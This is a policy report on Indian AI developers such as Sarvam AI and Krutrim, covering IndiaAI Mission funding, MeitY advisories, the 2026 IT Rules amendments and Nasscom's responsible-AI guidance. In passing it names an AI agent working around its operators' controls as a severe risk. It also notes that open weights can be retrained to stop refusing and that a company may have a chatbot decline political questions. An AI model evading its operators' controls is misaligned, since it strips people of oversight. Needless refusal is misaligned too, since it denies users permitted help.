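# How Indian AI Developers Such as Sarvam AI and Krutrim Approach Safety

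## Indian model developers and the IndiaAI Mission

Several Indian companies and university groups train their own large language models, the programs behind chatbots, voice assistants and translation tools. The two best known are Sarvam AI and Krutrim. Sarvam AI builds models for Indian languages and sells them to businesses and public bodies. Bhavish Aggarwal, founder of the ride-hailing company Ola, set up Krutrim in 2023. BharatGen, Soket, Gnani.ai, ZenteiQ and Chariot have also released models. Krutrim grew with private funding, while the others draw on the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) that pays for computing power, models, data and some safety research. Ministers and developers call the resulting models "sovereign", meaning that they are trained and run in India under Indian control.

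### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. PMIndia's announcement, *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, lists aims that include wider access to computing and investment in Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt to their own uses). In December 2024 the government set out the budget in a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament.

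| Part of the mission | What it pays for | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Subsidised access to GPUs, the chips that train and run models | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Development of Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | University courses and training labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
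| Application Development | Applications in fields such as farming and health | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Shared data for developers and researchers | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Responsible-AI projects, tools and guidelines | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets roughly one rupee for every 223 that go to computing. This shows how little the government set aside for safety work as such, but it is a poor measure of how much safety work happens, because a developer can pay for its own testing out of other funds. In its official description of the pillar, which TelecomTalk's *Cabinet Approves IndiaAI Mission With an Outlay of Rs 10,371.92 Crore Budget* reproduces, the government promises Indian-made tools and frameworks, guidelines, and "self-assessment checklists for innovators", but does not mention inspecting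 models before release. The pillar also funds safety research projects at universities.

The Mission's shared computing pool had reached 38,000 GPUs by December 2025, against an initial target of 10,000, according to PIB, the government's press office. Developers compete for access. According to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, MeitY called for foundation-model proposals in January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and received 67 proposals. It announced its first selections that April and had selected 12 teams by February 2026.

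The government reported larger figures in July 2026. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, told the Lok Sabha, parliament's lower house, that the government had identified 20 sovereign model proposals for support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt backs 20 indigenous AI models under IndiaAI Mission*. Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* adds, from the same reply, that five of the 20 had already produced public models and that the government had sanctioned 93 lakh (9.3 million) GPU hours. One GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so the total equals the whole pool of 38,000 chips running for about ten days.

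### How a model becomes a product

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers describe a model's size by its parameter count, so a "30B" model has 30 billion parameters. The model processes text in chunks called tokens, each a word or part of a word.

Developers first pre-train a model on enormous quantities of text. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company used 16 trillion tokens for its 30B model and 12 trillion for the 105B. It describes the data as a mixture of code, web pages, mathematics, specialist material and multilingual text, with a substantial share in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. After pre-training alone, a model can continue almost any text, and it can continue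 abusive text as readily as harmless text.

Developers fine-tune the model to answer questions by training it further on a smaller collection of prompts paired with good responses. Safety fine-tuning is part of this stage, and Sarvam added examples of risky requests paired with acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sarvam scored some answers by checking whether they were correct or whether code ran, and others against written criteria for things like following instructions.

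The public usually uses a model through a company's product, which adds a screen or phone interface, standing instructions that the user does not see, and often an output filter, which is separate software that blocks certain questions or answers. A filter does not change the model's parameters, so the company can add, loosen or remove it without retraining, and a chatbot's refusal may disappear within days. Fine-tuning can produce the same refusal, and the two can look identical from the outside.

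How people access a model matters as much to safety as how it was trained. With a hosted service, the model stays on the operator's computers and users send requests to it through an app or a programming interface (API). The operator can log and filter those requests, cut off an abuser, or quickly replace the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it, or train it to stop refusing requests. No one can recall the copies. Many developers do both. Sarvam sells API access to its 30B and 105B models and also offers the weights for download from Hugging Face, an international model library, and AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's own library. A test of a company's chatbot therefore covers the model and any filters or other software around it, unlike a test of the downloaded weights, which covers only the model.

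### Developers that the mission supports

In April 2025 MeitY picked Sarvam, the mission's flagship choice, to build a 70-billion-parameter multilingual model with reasoning and voice abilities. In early 2026 Sarvam instead released two models, with 30 and 105 billion parameters, which it trained from scratch in India on the mission's computers. The larger one runs Indus, the company's public assistant, and the smaller one runs Samvaad, its platform for automated customer conversations. Sarvam also makes speech models and a document reader. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the mission's support for the company at ₹246.72 crore in money and computing, about twelve times the entire Safe and Trusted AI allocation. The profile also describes work for the authority that runs Aadhaar, the national identity system. Sarvam is to supply voice interaction and fraud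 alerts in ten Indian languages on the authority's premises.

As Sarvam turned towards sales in November 2026, it appointed Sashikumar Sreedharan, formerly managing director of Google Cloud India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) read the appointment as a shift in priorities. Sarvam also drew criticism for a new service called Token Factory, which hosts Chinese as well as Indian models on GPUs in India, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). That same week, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned against dependence on foreign models. The backlash, covered in Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), was mostly about sovereignty, but the service also complicates safety.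 When Sarvam hosts a model that a Chinese company trained, that company has shaped what the model will refuse, and Sarvam controls only the filters, logs and terms of use around it. Knowing how Sarvam trains its own models therefore doesn't help in judging this part of its business.

BharatGen, the university-led entry, is a consortium around the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, and New Kerala lists it among the 12 teams on the ministry's shortlist. Gnani.ai is a speech-technology company whose model proposal is one of the 20 in the July 2026 reply. Both unveiled models at the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting the government hosted in February 2026. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* also lists Soket among the developers that launched models at the summit, but other accounts of the event omit it, and Soket's main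 model came later.

That model, EKA-1, was built by Soket, a Bengaluru company that was one of the mission's early choices and at first planned a model of 120 billion parameters. The mission released EKA-1 on 3 November 2026 with 26.3 billion parameters, and Soket trained it on about 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026). It covers English and all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Soket's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, describes it as suited to banking, financial services and cybersecurity. Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026) reported the launch of an open-weights version in early December, along with the new funding. Telecompaper's *India's Soket AI raises USD 27 million to develop AI foundation models* notes that the IndiaAI Mission led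 the round, with Bajaj Finance and others taking part. MeitY, which runs the mission, is therefore both Soket's leading backer and the ministry that tells AI companies how it interprets their legal duties.

ZenteiQ's small models, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, came out on the same day as EKA-1 and handle English and ten Indian languages. ZenteiQ aims them at defence, government, industry and education. In IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), chief executive Prof. Sashikumar stresses that the models can run on a mobile phone with no connection to the cloud, which keeps a user's data on the device. This helps privacy, but a company can't use its servers to filter or monitor a model running offline, so any safeguards must be in the model's parameters or in the app on the phone.

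Chariot Artificial Intelligence was among the first four teams that the mission selected, but its models are the newest. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that the government launched the company's language model and speech generator, both trained from scratch in India, on 26 November 2026. Chariot's technical contributions concern efficiency. One, IndicShift, maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, so a model can apply what it learns in one script to another. Chariot reports that IndicShift needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's equivalent and improves performance in Indian languages by 5 to 8 per cent with the same amount of computing. Another method trains models of three sizes together, for use in settings from data centres to phones.

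### Krutrim's retreat from model-building

Investors valued Krutrim at $1 billion in January 2024, making it India's first AI "unicorn". It opened a chatbot to the public the next month. In *Say hello to Kruti*, the company later conceded that this first version was prone to hallucinations, or confident false statements, and introduced a replacement called Kruti. The new assistant could book cabs, order food and pay bills, and it worked in 13 Indian languages. It ran on Krutrim's second language model, which has 12 billion parameters.

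Krutrim began cutting staff within months. It laid off nearly 200 people in 2025, and its linguistics team shrank from about 600 to about 400, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs*. Those who left included transcribers working in Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi, the sort of staff a developer needs to check what its model does in those languages. Kruti disappeared from app stores, the web and Ola's own app in spring 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline*. Ola promised on its site that the service would "return soon".

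In May 2026, Krutrim presented itself as a cloud company that rents computing power and tools to businesses. The version of the announcement in Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026) mentions a pause in chip design but does not explicitly say that work on language models has ended. Journalists drew that conclusion themselves. Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* (2026) called the move a significant change from building language models and chips, and Powered by AI's *India’s first GenAI unicorn shifts to cloud services* (2026) described a shift away from model development after months of little product news. More layoffs followed in July, this time in product and engineering, according to HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026).

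Contrary to the spring reports, *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026) listed Kruti as a working assistant in September. But it gave no date for Kruti's return, and the spring reports were based on error messages that anyone could see at the time. As of late 2026, Krutrim has most likely stopped, or nearly stopped, developing general language models without formally announcing it. Evidence about its safety practice therefore comes mostly from 2024 and 2025.

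The mission also appears never to have selected Krutrim. The ministry's statements and press reports on the selections name Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket, Gnani.ai, ZenteiQ, Chariot and the IT company Tech Mahindra, but not Krutrim. Those lists are incomplete, so they don't prove that Krutrim wasn't selected. Krutrim's own account of its finances in May 2026 also doesn't mention support from the mission.

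### What safety covers

Harmful output is the most familiar problem. A model might give instructions for violence or produce abuse aimed at a caste or religious community. Bias can be harder to spot, because each answer may look acceptable alone even when the model treats one group worse than another across thousands of answers, or serves Santali speakers less well than Hindi speakers. Privacy concerns both the personal details in training data and what users later type or say, which matters a lot when a developer's customer is the national identity authority. Misuse means using a working tool to cause harm. Sarvam's dubbing product clones voices, for instance, and fraudsters could use a cloned voice to impersonate someone.

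Reliability belongs on the list because these systems increasingly carry out tasks as well as talk, so their errors can do more than mislead users with invented facts. An assistant like Kruti, for example, could have paid the wrong bill if it had misread an instruction.

The last category is severe risk from highly capable models, such as substantial help with a large cyberattack or a biological weapon, or an AI agent that works around its operators' controls. How much weight this risk deserves depends on what a model can do. Sarvam's published comparisons of its 105B model with systems that foreign companies released in 2025 show mixed results. The model scored 45.0 on a test of repairing real software faults, against 68.1 for OpenAI's o4-mini, and 49.5 on a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, against 28.3 for o4-mini. Those scores put it some way behind the strongest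 models of late 2026, so for now everyday harms are more pressing for anyone assessing an Indian release. However, Sarvam has said it will train significantly larger models, including ones specialised for coding and for acting as agents.

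## Working out which government rules apply to a model release

India has no law written specifically for AI. A developer releasing a model must work out its duties from the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act), the IT Rules issued under it in 2021, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) also issues advisories that explain how it interprets companies' existing duties. For two weeks in March 2024, one advisory appeared to require government permission before some models could be released.

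### The Gemini row and the advisory of 1 March 2024

In late February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a "fascist" by mentioning accusations that he had carried out policies some experts consider fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, accused Google of breaking the IT Rules. Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI* reports that he had made a similar complaint in November 2023, after Gemini's predecessor Bard described the pro-government website OpIndia as biased and unreliable.

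MeitY issued its advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), within days. It applied to "all intermediaries / platforms". In Indian law, an intermediary is a service that stores or transmits content for others. It is protected from liability for that content, under what is called "safe harbour", only if it meets set duties.

The clause that caused the uproar required companies to get the government's "explicit permission" before making an "under-testing / unreliable" model available to users on the "Indian Internet". MeitY didn't define any of those terms, name an office to apply to, or set a deadline for its own answer. Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so an official could have applied the clause to any of them. Even with permission, a company had to label the model's output as possibly wrong, and MeitY suggested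 using a pop-up.

The remaining demands were not limited to unfinished models. Companies had to make sure that people did not use their AI tools to create or share unlawful content, and that the tools did not "permit any bias or discrimination" or threaten the integrity of elections, with a general election due the next month. They also had to warn users, in their terms of service, about the penalties for handling unlawful material. If a tool could produce text, sound or images that might be used as misinformation or a deepfake, the company had to attach a label or permanent identifier to help trace their origin. MeitY wanted each company to report within 15 days on what it had done.

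Krutrim had opened its error-prone first chatbot to the public only four days earlier, on 26 February. On a literal reading, the chatbot needed government permission.

But Chandrasekhar soon wrote on X that the advisory was for large platforms and not for start-ups, which IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, pointed out did not match the official text. On 4 March Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, narrowed it further to "significant social media intermediaries", a category that the IT Rules define by number of users. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) questions the assurance to start-ups, because neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules define a start-up and some start-ups have very large audiences. Krutrim, by then a unicorn, illustrates the difficulty. In practice, MeitY seems to have kept to what the ministers said.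 Inc42, an Indian business news site, reported that the ministry wrote to eight large companies, including Google, Microsoft and ShareChat, but not to Sarvam or Krutrim.

Founders still objected. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", and Pratik Desai of Kissan AI, which makes an assistant for farmers, called it demotivating. According to Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach*, the practical worry was that waiting for permission could put a start-up out of business before it had a working product, while bigger companies could afford the paperwork. The permission rule was meant to restrain Google, but it might therefore have protected Google from Indian competitors.

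Chandrasekhar defended the advisory as advice on avoiding legal trouble. He argued that platforms already had duties under IT and criminal law, so a company putting an experimental model on the public internet would best protect itself by labelling it and getting users' consent. A major platform, he said, should also ask the government first. This describes the labelling clause reasonably well, but it makes permission sound like an optional precaution, when the advisory's text made it a condition of release.

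### What changed on 15 March

MeitY replaced the advisory two weeks later. The new version dropped the permission clause but kept most of the rest, although people often describe the change as a withdrawal.

| Demand of 1 March 2024 | In the version of 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Gone |
| Status report to MeitY within 15 days | Gone, though companies still had to comply immediately |
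| Label on output that may be wrong | Stays, with a consent pop-up or something equivalent |
| No unlawful content under rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | Stays, and now extends to content that breaks any other law |
| No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Stays |
| Warning to users about penalties | Stays |
| Identifiers on possible misinformation or deepfakes | Stays, and now also covers whoever alters the item later |
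| Warning of prosecution | Stays |

The reworded labelling clause now covered "further development on such models" as well as the models themselves, according to the text that Inc42 quoted. An Indian developer that fine-tunes someone else's model for Tamil or Marathi would therefore have to label its version too.

Lawyers disagree about how much wider the new version was. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) describes it as extending the advisory from large platforms to all intermediaries and platforms, but MeitY had addressed the old version to all of them too. The limit to large platforms came from the ministers' remarks, and AZB & Partners noticed that MeitY did not put those remarks into the new text. Start-ups escaped the permission clause because MeitY dropped it for everyone, and they have never had a written exemption from the rest of the advisory. IAPP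 says the new version also widened the penalties, which is hard to reconcile with the March 1 text, where MeitY had already warned of prosecution under the IT Act and criminal law.

Nachiappan credits the government for the reversal. He thinks the ministry listened, returned responsibility to the companies and kept the ability to act if their tools spread misinformation. Apar Gupta, a lawyer and co-founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised the replacement as a continuing, vaguely worded demand for censorship.

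Gupta's criticism is strongest on bias. MeitY did not explain "bias" or "discrimination" in either version, so each company has to decide what the terms mean, as AZB & Partners observed. Clearer drafting alone would not solve this for chatbots. Pranesh Prakash, a fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, told Scroll.in that people who ask whether a politician is a fascist expect an answer that fits their own morals, and no chatbot can satisfy all of them. The safest course for a nervous company is to have its chatbot decline the question. Labelling a model as fallible is clear enough and costs very little, although JSA found no guidance on what an acceptable label looks like.

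### Whether an advisory can bind a model developer

MeitY named the IT Act and the IT Rules in the subject line of its 1 March advisory and referred to rule 3(1)(b) in the body, but it cited no provision that allows it to require permission before a release. AZB & Partners concluded that the 15 March version is not binding, because it consists of recommendations and MeitY did not issue it under any applicable provision of the act. Vaishnaw had told the press much the same. IAPP agrees that advisories are not binding rules in India, while JSA, more cautiously, wrote that the unclear legal basis raises questions about enforcement. According to Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal guides, the government made its 2026 changes to the IT Rules under section 87 of the act, which gives it the power to make binding rules.

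The government says it was only reminding companies of duties they already had. MeitY made this argument about an earlier advisory on deepfakes, dated 26 December 2023, which the March notices left in place. It told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that a company ignoring the duties in that advisory would be breaking the IT Rules. When an opposition member asked in July 2024 what the government was doing about generative AI, MeitY's reply, *HARMS OF GENERATIVE ARTIFICAIL INTELLIGENCE* (2024), cited the same rules, the loss of safe harbour under section 79 of the IT Act for companies that break them, and the data protection law.

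This argument works for only some clauses. The duty to warn users about penalties repeats rule 3(1)(c), so an intermediary has to meet it whatever the advisory's status. The duty on unlawful content largely repeats rule 3(1)(b). But MeitY was asking for something new on bias and on permission before release. No rule required such permission, and Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, told Scroll.in that the IT Rules "don't say anything about bias".

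Rule 3(1)(b) lists the kinds of content that intermediaries must act to keep their users from posting or sharing. They include:

- material that belongs to someone else and that the user has no right to share;
- patently false or misleading information;
- material that infringes copyright, patents or trademarks;
- impersonation of another person;
- anything that threatens India's unity, security, foreign relations or public order;
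- anything that breaks another law in force.

The government had also given itself the power to set up a fact-check unit to identify false information about government business. The Bombay High Court struck down that provision on 20 September 2024, according to Chambers and Partners. If it had survived, a ministry could have declared a chatbot's statement about the government false and expected platforms to act on it.

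More basically, the rule may not fit chatbots at all. Parliament wrote the definition of an intermediary for search engines, web hosts and social networks, which handle what other people have written, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, argued to Scroll.in that these answers aren't third-party information, so they can't breach a rule about it. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology policy site Medianama, added that a conversation with a chatbot is private until someone posts a screenshot, and thought the law should treat the person who posts it differently from the chatbot. Waghre said only that nobody agrees on whether chatbots are publishers or intermediaries.

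A company that falls outside the definition of an intermediary avoids the duties in the IT Rules, but it also has no safe harbour. If its chatbot defames someone, the company may be held responsible for the words as its own. Even without safe harbour, a company is liable only if a court finds that the content broke some law and that the company was responsible.

In July 2026, a member of the Lok Sabha asked whether chatbots are intermediaries and whether MeitY would issue separate guidelines for systems that generate content. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, replied that whether a chatbot is an intermediary depends on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). So a developer has to assess each product separately, and only a court can give a final answer.

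### The rules since 2024

The official Press Information Bureau (PIB) release on MeitY's India AI Governance Guidelines is dated 5 November 2025, although IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) places their publication "earlier this year". The guidelines grew out of a draft that the government circulated in January 2025, according to BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India’s AI Governance Guidelines*, and the work of a committee that MeitY set up that July. PIB says the committee's instructions included drawing on existing laws.

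The Guidelines set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas. They create no offences or penalties and leave much to industry self-regulation. They recommend that the government look for gaps in existing law on liability, data protection, copyright, content authentication and the misuse of generative AI, and they propose new bodies, including a safety institute. In December 2025 the government told parliament that it saw no need, at that stage, for a single AI law across all sectors.

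MeitY made binding changes on 10 February 2026, when it notified amendments to the IT Rules on "synthetically generated information". They took effect ten days later. Business Today (2026) reported that the definition covers audio, visual and audio-visual content. It does not include text on its own, which the 2024 advisories had covered. Intermediaries must label permissible synthetic content, attach metadata that makes it traceable, and use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making or spreading unlawful material. The legal news site Bar and Bench notes that they must also remind users at least once every three months that breaking a platform's rules can lead to suspension. Intermediaries now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after someone flags it, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal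 content*.

For Indian developers, this puts speech products under tighter rules than text chatbots. Sarvam's voice-cloning service is the sort of tool the amendments target. A small company may find the three-hour deadline hard to meet at night or across ten languages, and it will be tempted to remove content before checking it.

The data protection act requires "data fiduciaries", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, to protect that data and respect the rights of the people it describes. The act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves. This helps developers who train on web pages, but much of the information about a person on the web was posted by someone else. Under the timetable that the government published in November 2025, most of the act's duties do not take effect until May 2027. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP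 Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) treats this act and the IT Act together as the compliance framework for companies that use AI.

MeitY has also tried to give its advisories the legal force they lacked in 2024. On 30 March 2026 it published a draft rule 3(4) that would require intermediaries to comply with its written clarifications, advisories, codes of practice and similar instructions. JSA (2026) warned that intermediaries could lose safe harbour if they failed to comply. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explained that platforms could previously contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence.

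The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the ministry could bind companies through documents that have no legal basis, according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs*. Human Rights Watch (2026) also criticised a system in which officials' instructions would take the place of a court order or a formal government notification. Walia and Lal (2026), two lawyers at Khaitan & Co, thought the draft was meant to strengthen enforcement and suggested that the government wants to supervise platforms by directive over the longer term.

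The draft contains one safeguard, a requirement that MeitY state the legal basis of each instruction. The 15 March advisory would probably not meet this requirement as it stands, so MeitY would have to reissue it and name the legal power behind it. MeitY might struggle to find such a power for the clause on bias.

The rule was still only a proposal on 22 August 2026, when an official said that MeitY might notify it separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Anyone assessing a release should check the official gazette for it, because it would make legal protection conditional on following much of what is now only advice. In the meantime, MeitY continues to issue advisories, which can serve openness as well as control. In a December 2026 advisory, it called on platforms to show users the government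 takedown notices that affect them, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

A dedicated law now looks more likely than it did a year ago. Vaishnaw said in June 2026 that AI needed a new law because the world had changed so much since 2000, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper within a month, mainly about safety. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, reported that Vaishnaw wanted a "techno-legal approach", which combines regulation with technical tools, and wanted industry to play a large role in implementing it. Later that month he repeated that AI's risks justified a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasts this with the government's position in December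 2025 and notes that Vaishnaw did not set out any draft obligations.

The ministry did not publish the consultation paper that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and placed the delay in the context of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The paper will only open a consultation, and a bill would still have to follow. Until parliament passes one, developers have to work with the rules above.

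### One model, three kinds of release

Suppose a Bengaluru start-up trains a model that answers questions in text or speech. It releases the model in three ways on the same day: as open weights, as a paid API for businesses, and as a free chatbot for the public. The table shows how the rules of late 2026 most likely apply, though no court has tested most of these interpretations.

| Duty | Downloadable weights | Paid API | Public chatbot |
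|---|---|---|---|
| Act against unlawful content (IT Rules) | Probably falls on whoever runs a service with the model | Applies if the API counts as an intermediary | Applies if the chatbot counts as an intermediary |
| Label synthetic speech and add metadata (2026 amendments) | As above | As above, and the customer may have the same duty | As above |
| Remove flagged content within three hours (2026 amendments) | At most, a matter for the library hosting the file | Seldom relevant, since the API publishes nothing | Relevant if users can publish conversations |
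| Warn that answers may be wrong (15 March advisory, not binding) | On the download page or model card | In the documentation and contract | On the screen |
| Protect personal data (2023 act) | Training data | Training data, and any prompts kept for the start-up's own use | Training data, and what users type or say |

When the start-up releases the weights, it receives no prompts and transmits no answers, so it seems unlikely to count as an intermediary for the model's output. The library that hosts the file fits that description better, since it stores something on another's behalf. If a second company downloads the model and builds a voice app, that company has the users and must meet the labelling duties. It may be unable to do so unless the start-up supplied a way to mark speech, either in the model or alongside it. Indian law therefore puts little pressure on the developer when it releases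 weights, even though nobody can recall them. The same is broadly true of a model that runs offline on a phone, as ZenteiQ's can.

The API is the hardest case to classify. The start-up resembles an intermediary in that it receives customers' requests and sends back answers, but it also generates those answers, so Prasada's test of "functions" gives no clear result. A careful company would act as if the IT Rules applied, banning unlawful uses in its contract, filtering requests and marking the speech it generates. The division of privacy duties is clearer. If a hospital sends patients' questions through the API, the hospital has decided why and how to use the data, so it is the fiduciary, and the start-up processes the data on its behalf. That changes if the start-up keeps the questions to train its next model, because it is then using the data for its own purpose.

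A customer in a regulated industry must also answer to that industry's regulator. Soket promotes EKA-1 for banking, for example, and a bank that uses it remains answerable to the banking regulator for what the model tells account holders. Who trained the model matters little here. When Sarvam hosts Chinese models on Token Factory, Sarvam bears any duties that come with running the service.

The start-up has the most duties for its chatbot, because it deals with the public directly and controls the screen, the filters and the logs. It can put a warning beside each answer and mark every audio clip. It is also the data fiduciary for whatever people tell the chatbot, including their health or money troubles. Whether the start-up is an intermediary can depend on the product's design. It can reasonably argue that it isn't one if the chatbot only holds private conversations, but if users can publish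 a conversation through a public link, it is plainly hosting content for others, at least for that feature.

If a minister objected today to this chatbot's written answer about the prime minister, the government would have a weaker legal case than the row over Gemini suggested. The 2026 labelling rules don't cover plain text, and the ban on bias appears only in an advisory that MeitY's own head called non-binding. MeitY would have to argue that the answer falls under rule 3(1)(b) and that the rule applies to text the chatbot generated itself. But a start-up that depends on MeitY for its GPUs might well change the answer before anyone tested that argument.

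## Applying the voluntary guidelines and pledges

No binding Indian rule requires developers to red-team a model, publish its weaknesses or withhold it if it proves dangerous. Several voluntary documents describe how companies should take these steps. Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry, published guidelines in 2023 and a more practical playbook in 2024. Four Indian developers made two further pledges at the government's AI summit in February 2026. Companies from several countries made the strictest commitments, which cover severe risks, in Seoul in 2024, but no Indian developer is among the signatories.

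### Nasscom's guidelines of June 2023

Nasscom released its guidelines for generative AI on 5 June 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The harms it named include misinformation, intellectual property infringement and loss of privacy, according to MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023). Indian Startup News' *Nasscom unveils guidelines for responsible GenAI practices* also lists environmental damage and cyberattacks, and *Nasscom unveils guidelines for generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Fox Mandal, includes plagiarism in academic research.

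Researchers should follow privacy rules and publicly disclose certain facts about their projects. Developers should assess risks and keep internal oversight throughout a product's life, make its outputs explainable, and give people a way to complain. Users have obligations too, as Business Standard's *Regulating AI* noted, but they can't do much without the developer's help. Nasscom's recommendations include giving users information and control, according to the magazine Frontline. A consortium such as BharatGen, which does university research and releases models, would have the duties of both researchers and developers.

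Nasscom's most useful recommendation for outsiders is that developers publish the sources of their data and algorithms unless there are legitimate concerns about public safety, as Indian Startup News reported. This exception might cover prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, but hardly the names of the websites in a training set. Fox Mandal's summary has a broader exception, under which developers need to share only "non-proprietary" information about the rest of the development process, and a company can call almost anything proprietary. When Sarvam released its 30B and 105B models, it described the types of text it had used and gave the number of tokens, but did not list the sources. Whether that follows Nasscom's advice depends on whether a company may treat its data sources as a trade secret.

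Nasscom gave little detail on how to apply its guidelines. Frontline pointed out that they were not an operational manual, and MediaNama questioned whether and how companies would implement them. Anivar Aravind, a public-interest technologist in Bengaluru, welcomed them but told Frontline that the rollout of products needed more attention, because India's limited datasets make bias more likely. Ashish Aggarwal, Nasscom's head of public policy, presented the guidelines as a starting point. In *Firms coming forward to understand generative AI guidelines*, he told Lele that they were the first industry-led attempt at common standards.

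### How the Developer's Playbook works

In November 2024 Nasscom followed up with *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* (Shekhar and Mithal, 2024), which developers can work through step by step. It contains three guides. One is for discriminative models, which sort or predict things, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. Another is for generative models, and the last is for applications that use either kind. A company like Sarvam, which makes both a generative model and the assistant that runs on it, needs the last two.

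A senior MeitY official, Abhishek Singh, wrote the foreword and linked the Playbook to the IndiaAI Mission's safety pillar. Soket's founder, Abhishek Upperwal, gave feedback on it, although the credits list his company as "Socket Labs". Nobody from Sarvam or Krutrim appears in the credits.

Each guide covers the same four stages of a system's life. It lists risks under each stage and, under each risk, gives instructions that Nasscom calls "prompts", which are unrelated to the prompts people type into a chatbot. The generative-model guide lists 12 risks.

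| Stage | Risks in the generative-model guide |
|---|---|
| Conception | The model doesn't suit its purpose; nobody is clearly accountable for it |
| Collecting and using data | Breach of privacy law; biased, dangerous or illegal output; unauthorised use of other data; a data breach |
| Design, development and testing | Improper use of someone else's model; improper use of outside or AI-written code; weak security and robustness; too little openness about the model |
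| Deployment, monitoring and maintenance | Uncontrolled release; unintended or malicious use by others |

At the conception stage, a developer writes down what the model is for, who will deploy it, whom it will affect, and the likely benefits and harms for each group. It also decides which errors to measure and who is responsible for human oversight.

The guide covers personal data in the most detail. A developer first checks whether the data protection act exempts the data as "publicly available". Shekhar and Mithal note that the act does not define this phrase. If the data isn't exempt and the act doesn't otherwise allow its use, the developer needs the person's consent. If the person later withdraws consent, the developer should stop using the data and erase it, unless a law requires otherwise. Erasing data from a trained model is very hard because one person's details may have slightly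 changed billions of parameters. Where erasure is technically impossible, the developer should record the problem for internal assessors or outside auditors, though this record would not excuse the company from complying with the act.

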